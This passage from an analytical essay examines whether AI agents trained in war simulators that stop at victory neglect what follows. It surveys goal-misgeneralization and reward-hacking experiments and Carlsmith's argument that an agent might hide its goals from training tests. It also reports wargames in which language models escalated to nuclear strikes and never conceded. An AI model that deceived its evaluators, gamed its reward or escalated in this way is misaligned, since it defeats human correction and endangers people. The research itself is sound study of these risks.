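They may still fight because they disagree about *p*, and neither can trust the other's claims, since each gains by exaggerating its strength. Suppose Blue puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and Red puts Blue's chance at 0.5. Blue will accept no less than 0.7 and Red will give up no more than 0.6, so no deal is possible. Battles provide evidence of strength that is harder to fake than speeches. If defeats raise Red's estimate to 0.65, Red will give up as much as 0.75, and both will accept a settlement that gives Blue 0.72.

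That settlement leaves Red with 0.28 of the province, while Red expects 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 from fighting on. But if Red thinks Blue will return to seize the rest with probability *q*, the settlement is worth only 0.28(1 − *q*) to Red, which falls below 0.25 once *q* exceeds about 11 percent. A fairly small fear of betrayal can therefore keep a losing side in the war. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but neither can make its own promise believable.

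Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) uses commitment problems to explain why states sometimes fight on after terrible news. In late May 1940, with France collapsing, the British war cabinet considered exploring peace terms through Italy and decided against it. Hitler had already broken the Munich agreement, so his signature on another agreement meant little. Reiter argues that a state in this position may aim for total victory, because an enemy that has lost its army or had its government replaced cannot break its word.

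Leaders also consider their own fate. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that some rulers expect exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat, particularly in regimes that are neither democratic nor repressive enough to survive the public's anger. Such a ruler has little to lose from a worse defeat, and may gamble on a long war even when better information gives them reason to settle. Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War.

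These theories suggest two ways in which a campaign that wins battles can make a war harder to end. Breaking a local truce to capture a bridge gives the enemy a reason to raise its estimate of *q*. Killing the enemy's leaders may paralyze its army, but it can also remove the only people who could get the army to obey an order to stop fighting, as Hirohito did with Japan's forces. If an agent's simulator ends the war when enemy units are destroyed, the agent benefits from capturing the bridge and paralyzing the army, but never encounters an enemy that refuses to surrender because of the broken truce or the killings.

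### Offers an agent cannot make

The hypothetical plan B, which wins slightly less often than plan A, is to encircle the enemy and offer terms. An agent in one of the combat simulators described earlier could encircle the enemy but could not offer terms, because the simulator has no action for doing so. Training in that simulator therefore cannot teach the agent when to make an offer.

A simulation would need an enemy that can accept terms, as well as a way for the agent to offer them. If the enemy fights to the last unit regardless of what it is offered, offers earn nothing and the agent learns not to make them. The enemy would need some view of its prospects, some reason to distrust the agent and some leader whose survival depends on the result. Programmers would have to decide how strong each of these is, and they would have a lot of freedom in doing so because researchers disagree about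 real settlements.

An agent that receives +1 for total victory and 0 for anything less has no reason to accept a settlement worth 72 percent of the province if it puts its chance of winning at 80 percent. A government that counts the losses it would suffer in the final battles might well accept.

Enforcing peace terms takes time, so the main difficulty arises if a training episode ends when the settlement is signed. The agent would then learn to agree to whatever terms scored best at signing, and it might promise a great deal because it would never have to keep its promises. It would have no experience of inspecting a weapons depot, deciding whether a shooting at the border was an accident, or withdrawing troops on schedule when keeping them in place would be convenient.

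Researchers have trained agents to negotiate in games that continue after the deal. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let agents agree on joint moves in a game of shifting alliances set before the First World War. Agents that could make agreements did better than those that could not, but they were vulnerable to players that broke them. Cheating lost most of its advantage when the other agents tended to punish it later in the game. This is some evidence that agents can learn the value of enforcement from experience, although a board game is far simpler than an armistice.

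### What makes a cease-fire last

A designer who extended a simulator past the cease-fire would need to know what makes real cease-fires hold. Andrew Mack reports on the blog *Political Violence at a Glance* that violence recurred after 32 percent of peace agreements and 38 percent of cease-fires between 1950 and 2004. He adds that the renewed violence is often much smaller than the original war, and that groups that never signed sometimes start it.

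Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, examined whether the content of an agreement affects how long peace lasts, using data on 48 cease-fires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting resumes at a given time among cease-fires that have survived until then. The method can also include cease-fires that were still holding when the data ended. States willing to sign a demanding agreement were probably less likely to fight again anyway, so Fortna adjusted for other influences on whether peace would last, such as how decisive the victory had been. She found that demilitarized zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

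The Korean armistice of July 1953 created a demilitarized zone four kilometers wide and a joint commission to deal with violations. Full-scale war has not returned. The presence of American troops may explain much of this, and we can't separate their effect from that of the zone by looking at one case. The negotiations show that territory is a poor measure of progress toward peace. The front moved little during the two years of talks, and much of the argument was over whether prisoners had to go home against their will.

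Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and guarantees help but think the terms matter more. A side that believes another war would get it better terms has a reason to start one, even if the settlement provides for inspections. They found that cease-fires were significantly more likely to fail if outsiders had pressed for them, and more likely to last if the outcomes of battles had been consistent. Both results fit the bargaining account. Consistent outcomes give the two sides similar estimates of *p*, while outside pressure can stop the fighting when they still disagree.

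The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, since terms and enforcement could both matter. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter 2008) poses a more serious challenge to Fortna. It extended her data to cease-fires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of the agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the victor had imposed a new government on the loser. This effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy.

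A later study, *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina 2020), also complicates the finding about outside pressure. It separated kinds of pressure over the same period, 1914 to 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with the breakdown of cease-fires and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. Outsiders choose which wars to interfere in, so Pechenkina also compared cease-fires that were as similar as possible except for the pressure, and the results held. If she is right, the problem with low-effort diplomatic pressure may be that it stops once the parties have signed.

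Taken at face value, some of this research counts against premise 3. If consistent victories and new governments lead to longer peace, an agent that wins every battle and takes the enemy's capital may leave a better aftermath than one that stops early to negotiate. That could well be true if the only question is whether the same two states go to war again.

But a country under a government that its conqueror installed is unlikely to attack the conqueror soon, and it can have a ruinous civil war without ending the peace that Lo and colleagues measured. Iraq after 2003 would count as a success by this measure. *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, an article in *International Security*, analyzed foreign interventions in the Congo Wars and a new set of cases, and concluded that imposing a new regime damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Downes's later findings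 on regime change support this conclusion. The studies cover different periods and outcomes, and a designer could justify quite different simulators by choosing among them.

Recent truces show how much can depend on parties outside the fighting. *From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive* (Wise, 2026) describes the two-week truce that Pakistan brokered between the United States and Iran on April 7, 2026. Public statements mentioned no outside monitor and no agreed definition of a violation. Delegations then held a single 21-hour negotiating session without settling the larger questions. In Wise's judgment, the truce seems to have lasted into May because Saudi Arabia and other American allies in the Gulf refused to help with a naval escort operation that Iran had threatened to answer with attacks. The truce between Israel and Lebanon did not formally include Hezbollah, the armed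 group that Israel was fighting. A simulator that includes only two players and a signed agreement could not represent either situation.

Wise also cites research using a University of Edinburgh database of written agreements. The research found that violence stopped for longer when cease-fires included longer-term commitments to reduce each side's ability to commit violence, such as disbanding units. This agrees with Fortna more than with Lo and colleagues, but parties willing to make peace may again be more likely to accept such commitments.

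### A good name when the game has a last round

A state's conduct in one war may also affect how others treat it in the next. Game theorists have studied when building a reputation is worth the sacrifice, and the answer depends heavily on whether the players know when the game will end.

Reinhard Selten set out the problem in "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978). A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If the rival enters and the chain shares the market, each earns 2. If the rival enters and the chain starts a price war, each earns 0.

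In the last town, no later rival is watching, so the chain will share the market and take 2 rather than fight and take 0. The rival knows this and enters. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't frighten off the 20th rival, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain earns only 40. Yet it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals so that the rest stay away. If two price wars frightened off the next 17 rivals and the chain shared the last town, it would earn 17 × 5 + 2 = 87. Selten thought the backward induction was correct but admitted that he would fight in the chain's place, which is why he called it a paradox.

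In "Reputation and Imperfect Information" (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson resolved much of the paradox by making the rivals slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the chain is "tough" and prefers price wars to sharing the market. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate a tough one, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it isn't tough.

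With Selten's payoffs, the effect is easy to calculate. The last rival stays out only if it thinks the chance of a tough chain is above one half. One town earlier, an ordinary chain also fights some of the time to protect its name. This doubles the chance of a price war, so a belief of one quarter is enough to keep the rival out. The required belief halves again with each earlier town. A rival with *n* towns left, including its own, stays out if

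$$\Pr(\text{tough}) > \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

A belief of 1 percent is enough when seven or more towns remain, since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8 percent. The first 14 rivals therefore stay out, and entry occurs only in the last six towns. With 200 towns, the first 194 would stay out. Even a tiny doubt makes reputation valuable until near the end of the game.

Reputation can also survive if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose one price war would deter every later rival, and sharing the market once would lead them all to enter. With the same payoffs, fighting is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 40 percent.

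### What a reset erases

An agent trained in simulated wars can learn to value its reputation within an episode if the other simulated actors remember its conduct and can respond to it. In the spring of 1945, many German soldiers went west to surrender to the Americans or British because they feared Soviet captivity. A simulator in which enemy units surrendered more readily to a side that treated prisoners well would reward good treatment as long as there were more prisoners to take.

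A government has to deal with the same neighbors for decades, but resetting the simulation erases all memory of the previous war. In the next episode, the enemy has no record of what happened to the prisoners, the neighbors have no opinion of the agent, and the reward from the previous war is already final.

The agent can tell when victory is coming and can bring it about, whereas the chain store can't choose which town is last. An agent about to take the capital can promise the garrison safe passage, attack it on the road and end the episode before anyone responds. If this deception raises the chance of winning even slightly, training will favor it. The agent may have kept its word for the whole campaign until then, so a staff that judged its honesty by the first fifty days would be badly misled about how it would act on the last day.

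Opponents in training are often learning programs themselves. If the agent breaks its truces in thousands of episodes, such an opponent will learn to refuse them, and the refusals will look much like the effect of a bad reputation. However, ordinary training credits an action only with rewards that come later in the same episode. The refusals lower the agent's rewards, but no training signal connects them to the truces it broke in earlier episodes.

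Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule so that each agent accounts for how its behavior will change what the other learns next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, two such agents each learned to cooperate as long as the other did, while ordinary learners mostly ended up cheating each other. The problem can therefore be fixed in principle, but only by deliberately changing the learning method.

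### Whether governments judge each other by past conduct

All this matters less if real governments largely ignore one another's records. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) shaped American thinking about deterrence, believed that governments watch these records closely. He saw a country's commitments as interdependent, because giving way in one place would lead rivals to expect it to give way elsewhere. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, he judged the loss of 30,000 American lives in Korea "undoubtedly worth it" for its effect on Soviet expectations. They also cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that listed protecting the country's reputation as 70 percent of the reason for staying in Vietnam.

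Jonathan Mercer disagreed in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), drawing on psychology and crises before the First World War. He argued that people tend to attribute the other side's behavior to its character when they dislike it and to circumstances when they like it. An adversary that stands firm may therefore earn a reputation for resolve, but one that backs down seldom earns a reputation for weakness, because its rivals think the situation forced it to.

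Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) argues that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time. Nikita Khrushchev let a deadline over West Berlin pass in 1959, but Western leaders still took his renewed threat seriously in 1961. On this view, governments mostly waste the lives and money they spend on looking resolute.

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the skeptics relied on the wrong evidence. Leaders in a crisis may discuss an opponent's resolve without mentioning its past conduct, even when that conduct shaped their opinion. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that studying crises misses the cases in which a strong reputation prevented one. They therefore tested whether past conduct predicts new disputes. Across a broad range of historical disputes, countries that had capitulated were twice as likely to face another challenge,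 and countries that had fought through to victory faced fewer challenges. The opponent that had won the concession became especially bold, but other states also became bolder, and the effect outlasted changes of leader.

A state with a hypothetical 5 percent chance of facing a new challenge each year has about a 40 percent chance of facing at least one over ten years. If the annual chance doubles to 10 percent, the ten-year chance rises to about 65 percent.

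Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whose earlier article they were criticizing, replied in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that their data record who won the last dispute, not how willing others think a state is to risk war. Perhaps states that are good at winning attract fewer challengers. Her evidence is that the United States carried out every such threat it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007, yet since the Cold War its threats have failed more often than not. She writes that Saddam Hussein believed in 2003 that the Americans would attack but doubted that they would make the sacrifices needed to remove him.

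Her objection to the measure is strong, since winning reveals strength as well as resolve. But it doesn't fully restore the skeptics' position, and she accepts that a state that never kept its commitments would have trouble being believed. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports that scholars increasingly agree that reputations exist and attach to both states and leaders. Scholars still dispute how much those reputations are worth.

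If Mercer and Press are right, an agent's indifference to reputation does less harm than the argument for premise 3 implies, at least where resolve is concerned. Even if they are wrong, an agent trained to win would often protect its side's reputation for resolve by accident, because winning builds it. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a dissertation, combines survey experiments, including one on British members of Parliament, with statistics and historical cases. It finds that backing down does harm a state's reputation for resolve, but that fighting can harm it too if the war leaves the country visibly weary. An agent that wins by exhausting its own side could therefore be an exception and invite the next challenge.

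The skeptics' view also suggests another fault in scoring every war as a win or a loss. An agent that gets −1 for withdrawing and −1 for losing the whole army has no reason to withdraw while any chance of victory remains. If backing down does little lasting damage, as Press's argument implies, such an agent would advise governments to stay in bad wars that they could often leave with fairly little harm.

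A reputation for keeping promises is different from a reputation for being willing to fight. Mercer and Press were mainly concerned with whether others believe a state will fight, so their findings don't show that a state can break its word without consequences. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research in which countries that honored their alliances were more sought after as partners and got better terms. Winning a war doesn't protect a reputation for keeping promises, and the agent that attacks a garrison after promising it safe passage would damage its own.

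## Whether training that stops at victory fixes what an agent wants

Premise 4 is that an agent that ignored the aftermath in training will keep ignoring it when it advises on a real war. In several well-known experiments that seem to support this, agents learned the wrong goal and kept pursuing it in new settings. Most of these experiments concern a different fault from the one in premise 2, because an agent that wins simulated wars and disregards what follows has usually learned exactly the goal its reward specified.

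### A wrong reward or a wrong lesson

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes what the designers wish for, the reward they write down, and the goal that best describes what the agent does. In reward misspecification, the reward leaves out or distorts something the designers care about. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the agent learns some other goal that earned just as much reward in training.

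Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent doing something unintended still scores well on its training reward if that reward was misspecified, but scores badly on it if the agent misgeneralized.

The agent that prefers plan A to plan B wins 90 percent of the time and earns 0.80 at victory, the most that either plan offers. An agent that acquired the government's goal would choose B and earn 0.70, so training would push it back toward A. The reward is at fault, because the government's goal did not fit the training data.

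The diagnosis would change if the reward were sound but the training wars were too narrow. Suppose a panel of officials scores every finished campaign and would deduct points for a ruined city, but all the training wars take place in empty desert. An agent that aims to win then earns the same score as one that aims to win without wrecking the country. If an agent learned the first aim and then flattened a real city, it would be misgeneralizing, because the panel would deduct points if it scored that campaign.

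The two faults need different remedies, since training on more varied wars would help the desert agent but not the one with the wrong reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that they can also occur together. For example, designers might leave the aftermath out of the reward and also get an agent that chases enemy units when it should be taking the capital.

### Three goals that agree until the capital falls

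An agent might train in wars where three things always happen together: Blue destroys Red's forces, the program registers a victory, and Blue's political leaders get what they want. It could learn to pursue any of these, and its training record would be the same.

An agent that pursues the destruction of enemy forces would keep looking for them after the capital falls. It might target soldiers who had gone home with their rifles, as well as a surrendered division that the government hoped would guard the ministries.

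If the agent pursues the program's victory state, such as Blue troops in the capital, it has already succeeded. It would have no preference about anything else unless Blue could lose the city again, in which case it might concentrate the army there and leave the rest of the country to armed gangs.

An agent that pursued the leaders' aims would first have to find out what the leaders now wanted, which might be a signed surrender, a local administration that could run the waterworks, or an early withdrawal.

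Training that stops at victory does not determine how an agent behaves afterward. A neural network policy will produce orders for any situation it is given, including an occupied city, but training changed its orders for an occupation only as a side effect of adjusting its orders for battles. Two copies that fight identically could therefore behave differently on the first day of an occupation because they were initialized with different random numbers.

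Some of what these agents did after victory would be incompetence. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra training would be enough. An agent whose available orders don't include appointing a mayor or repairing a pump doesn't meet that condition.

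The choice between plans A and B is different, because the agent makes it before the capital falls, in situations like those it met thousands of times in training. If the real war resembles the simulated ones, the agent doesn't need to generalize unusually well to keep choosing A. Premise 4 is therefore more secure for how the agent chooses a campaign than for how it conducts an occupation.

### The founding experiments

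Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

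They also tested what the agent would do beyond the point where its training levels stopped, by making the end wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. Its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, so its behavior did not match its estimate. This is a small piece of evidence that an agent carried past its final state may continue what got it there, as an army would if it kept advancing after victory.

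In a second game, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this counts as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the mouse to seek the line. A combat simulator could contain the same ambiguity if all its enemies wore Red's uniform and carried weapons. After the war, the agent would meet unarmed men in uniform and armed men without one, and its training would not determine which of them were enemies.

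A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Destroying enemy units could become a similar habit if it had always been a step toward winning in training.

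Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish agents with the wrong goal from agents that had broken down. They compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal and that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small test world, the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was above 0.999 when it went to the goal's old location and 0.07 when it got stuck. The method becomes impractical in large worlds. It also doesn't specify how low the reward must be to count as a failure, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In a war, somebody would have to decide how much unrest counts as a failure.

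### Agents trained on short and long episodes

One experiment by Shah and colleagues is much closer to the argument about war, because it varied only episode length. An agent moves around a board with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 for touching a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the contact destroys both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained ten agents at each of three episode lengths (25, 100 and 200 steps). They set aside the best and worst performers at each length and tested the remaining eight from each group on 200-step episodes.

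Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes learned to gather shields. In the longer test, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps had experienced a board without monsters and behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

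This is true goal misgeneralization, since apples earned a point and shields earned nothing in every version. The effect was only partial, and agents trained on 25 steps still ate some apples. An agent trained in a war simulator that stops at victory learns even less about peace, because nothing in the simulator corresponds to the apples. But the 100-step result is encouraging because it suggests that, if the reward is right, an agent may need to see only enough peacetime to learn that peace differs from war.

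Feedback after training may not help. In another of the team's examples, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. A strategist could likewise receive daily reports of riots and keep issuing the orders that caused them.

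An agent that kept learning on the job might eventually correct itself. Shah and colleagues tried this with an agent that earned points for chopping trees. Its world never reset, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent became good at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees, and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the forest never recovered. A government could hardly let a strategist do this kind of damage in order to learn about occupations.

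The researchers built many of these examples to produce the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### How much variety is enough

More recent work has measured how many training episodes must separate the intended goal from its rival. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, begin with a proof that a few may not be enough. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let a share α of the training levels separate the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

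$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha)\times 0 = \alpha$$

Real training stops near the best possible policy. If it stops within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the wrong policy can pass as good enough. That policy may then do very badly in a world where most situations separate the goals.

In tests with simulated mice in mazes, agents given ordinary random training learned the wrong goal in two of three games until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third game, about 1 percent was enough. Together with the 2 percent figure from CoinRun, these results suggest that the share of such levels needed varies by game.

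A different training method, which chooses levels by regret, needed fewer such levels. Regret is the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best score anyone could achieve there. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where regret is highest, so an agent that ignores the cheese soon meets many levels where doing so scores badly. In one maze game, every version of this method worked when 1 percent of the levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it needed the exact best possible score, which nobody can calculate for a war. With estimated scores, one version did worse than ordinary training on random levels in the most complex game.

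All of this assumes that the reward is correct on the levels that separate the goals. If the plans are scored at victory, plan A is better and has zero regret, so the adversary would have no reason to pick the wars in which A ruins the country. If the score counts the whole insurgency at *L* = 1, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.53, so choosing A has a regret of 0.27 and the adversary would pick those wars.

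Adding a few longer wars to the training could also fall short. Suppose a share α of the training wars run for 96 months after victory, with the insurgency counted in full, and the rest stop at victory. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart would in effect count only a share α of the insurgency. At *L* = 1 it would choose B only once α exceeds about 0.27, so at ten percent A would still score well above B. In the maze games, the ordinary levels didn't favor either goal, but here every war that stops at victory rewards the agent for choosing A. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart, perhaps because only the longer wars include civilians, might learn to choose B in the longer wars and A in the others.

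Research on language models gives some further support to premise 4 in cases where the reward is flawed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that had learned to exploit flawed rewards in low-stakes tasks later found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from tests in small grid worlds that such behavior is a structural result of capable models optimizing an imperfect reward, and that better exploration alone may not remove it.

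Greater skill at long tasks would not solve the problem either. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that some methods let agents trained to reach nearby goals reach distant ones as well. *Tape* (2026) found that agents trained on 32-step puzzles did somewhat worse at 64 steps, but this is weak evidence because they solved fewer than one in ten at either length. Both papers concern agents' ability rather than their goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a better model of the world can make matters worse if an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent plans more competently toward it. A strategist that understood politics better might use the knowledge only to take the capital sooner.

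### Incentives that cross the boundary

An agent trained only up to victory may also fail to be indifferent to what follows. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could defect or cooperate in each round. Defecting earned an extra half point immediately, while cooperating earned an extra point in the next round. The discount factor was zero, so only the current round's reward should have counted, and the learners should always have defected.

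A simple learner defected. But a learner using Q-learning, which keeps a running average of what each action has earned, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, and rewards were high after cooperation and low after defection. The averages therefore made cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting always gave a higher reward in the round itself.

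Krueger and colleagues found a stronger effect with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but those that happened to cooperate made their own later rounds better, so they scored higher and were copied. The effect grew with larger populations and more frequent copying.

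If a war simulator resets completely after each war, the way one war ends has no effect on how the next begins. The incentive to consider what follows victory could return if each war began where the last one ended, or if each agent kept its own opponents and they remembered broken truces. Ordinary training would still not connect a broken truce to opponents' refusals of truces in later wars, but selection among agents could. That selection would not necessarily favor a good peace, because if the same enemy had to fight again in the next episode, it might favor agents that left the enemy without an army, an industry or enough to eat.

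The researchers largely removed the effect in their simple tests by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. This did not work well in a simulated news service, where the learners could change their readers' interests. Designers who want an agent to ignore later episodes therefore need to test whether it does.

### Goals with no end date

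Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". Designers may use the word for one simulated war because it is a natural unit. The word can also mean the span of time over which the consequences of an agent's actions affect its training, and this span shapes the agent's incentives. The span may be longer than one war, as it was for the cooperating learners.

He argues that an agent's goals could reach further still. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. "Collect coins" would earn the reward, and so would "collect as many coins as possible over all time", because both goals usually lead to the same actions within ten minutes. Goals don't have time limits by default. A model may also measure time in simulated steps, and it is unclear how a limit of 2,000 steps would translate into calendar time.

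The goal "hold the capital" has no end date either. An agent that learned this goal would care about the aftermath of the war, but for a reason nobody chose. It would want to suppress an insurgency, by mass internment if that worked best, and it would count handing the city to an elected local government as a loss. The occupying government might be better off with an agent that didn't care about the aftermath, since that agent would at least have no reason to oppose a withdrawal.

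Carlsmith's main reason for doubt is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it costs reward within the episode. An agent that chose plan B for the sake of a quieter occupation would lose 0.10 at victory, and training would weaken whatever had led it to choose B. Concern for the aftermath could survive more easily if it were too weak to change plans in training. Let an agent that can foresee insurgencies give them a weight *w*. It chooses B if

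$$0.37\,L\,w > 0.10$$

With *w* = 0.1, the agent would choose A whenever *L* is 1, and training would have nothing to correct. In a real insurgency where *L* is 5, it would choose B. An agent could therefore seem indifferent to the aftermath throughout training and still give it some weight when the stakes were higher. But the agent would have to know what an insurgency is, and one that has only seen unit positions does not.

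Designers can try to find out whether an agent cares about what happens after an episode by offering it more reward later if it accepts less now. Carlsmith thinks this test should often work until the agent understands how it is being trained. After that, the agent might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its goal, and the test would not reveal that goal. This worry applies to systems with broad knowledge, such as language models, rather than to an agent that has only played a combat game.

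### A test with matched agents

Researchers could adapt the experiment with apples and monsters to test premises 2 and 4 directly, by training matched agents with and without a simulated aftermath. None of the studies described here has done this for a war, though others may have.

Three groups of agents could fight the same training wars up to the fall of the capital. For the first group, each war would end there. For the second, it would continue for 96 more months without any reward. For the third, it would also continue for 96 months, but the reward would fall if an insurgency broke out. A fixed script would govern the occupied country in every case, so the groups could differ only in how they had won. The researchers would then test all the agents in unfamiliar wars that continued for 96 months after the capital fell.

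They would mainly measure how much of its chance of victory each agent gives up to make an insurgency less likely. They could offer it pairs of plans like A and B whose chances of winning differ by zero to ten percentage points. If the missing reward is the whole problem, only the last group should accept a lower chance of winning. If that group did so in familiar wars but not in new ones, it would have misgeneralized. If the agents that saw the aftermath but were not rewarded for it also did so, they would have come to care about it without being trained to, and the researchers would need to find out whether they valued a working local government or only an absence of attacks.

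Each group would need at least about ten copies, because an agent's behavior can vary by chance where the reward doesn't determine it. Some test wars should also separate the three goals, for instance by having Red's army surrender intact or Blue's leaders call off the campaign the day before the capital falls.

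## How language models behave when a wargame has a deadline

Premise 5 is that neither human direction nor an agent's other knowledge corrects its indifference to the aftermath. Language models are the main test of the claim about knowledge, because they are trained on accounts of many occupations and broken truces. Military staff planning to capture a capital could ask one what usually happens to the police, the ministries and the defeated army, and would probably get a sensible answer.

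Predicting the aftermath correctly doesn't guarantee a sensible plan. Suppose a model correctly predicts that plan A is more likely than plan B to lead to an insurgency. If its instructions ask for the plan most likely to take the city by the end of the month, it can report that risk and still recommend A, because it gives no weight to what happens afterward.

A stated horizon is an end date written into the model's instructions, such as the end of the month. A trained horizon is the span over which rewards shaped the model during training. A staff officer can remove a stated horizon by rewriting a sentence, but no change to the instructions removes a trained one.

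### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Researchers have been putting language models in charge of imaginary countries for several years. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The most detailed evidence on deadlines comes from a later experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London.

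In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

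The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a number hidden from the models, ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Pulling all forces back to their starting positions scored 0, and a nuclear strike on a military target scored 450. Territory shifted toward the side that chose the more escalatory action, and a lead of 5 points ended the game immediately.

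Nine games had no deadline, although the players were told that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
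| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |

Claude and Gemini behaved much the same with and without a deadline. Claude won less often under deadlines mainly because GPT-5.2 escalated much further. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before striking them).

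On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover." It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and was close to outright victory. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, a swing of about nine points. A threat can't move a front line that fast in a real war, but Payne uses the territory score to represent strategic advantage in general.

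Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) focused on the nuclear weapons. Payne counted 95 percent of games as reaching the level of tactical nuclear use. The actions the models never took are at least as interesting for the question of how wars end.

### Eight ways to concede, all unused

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

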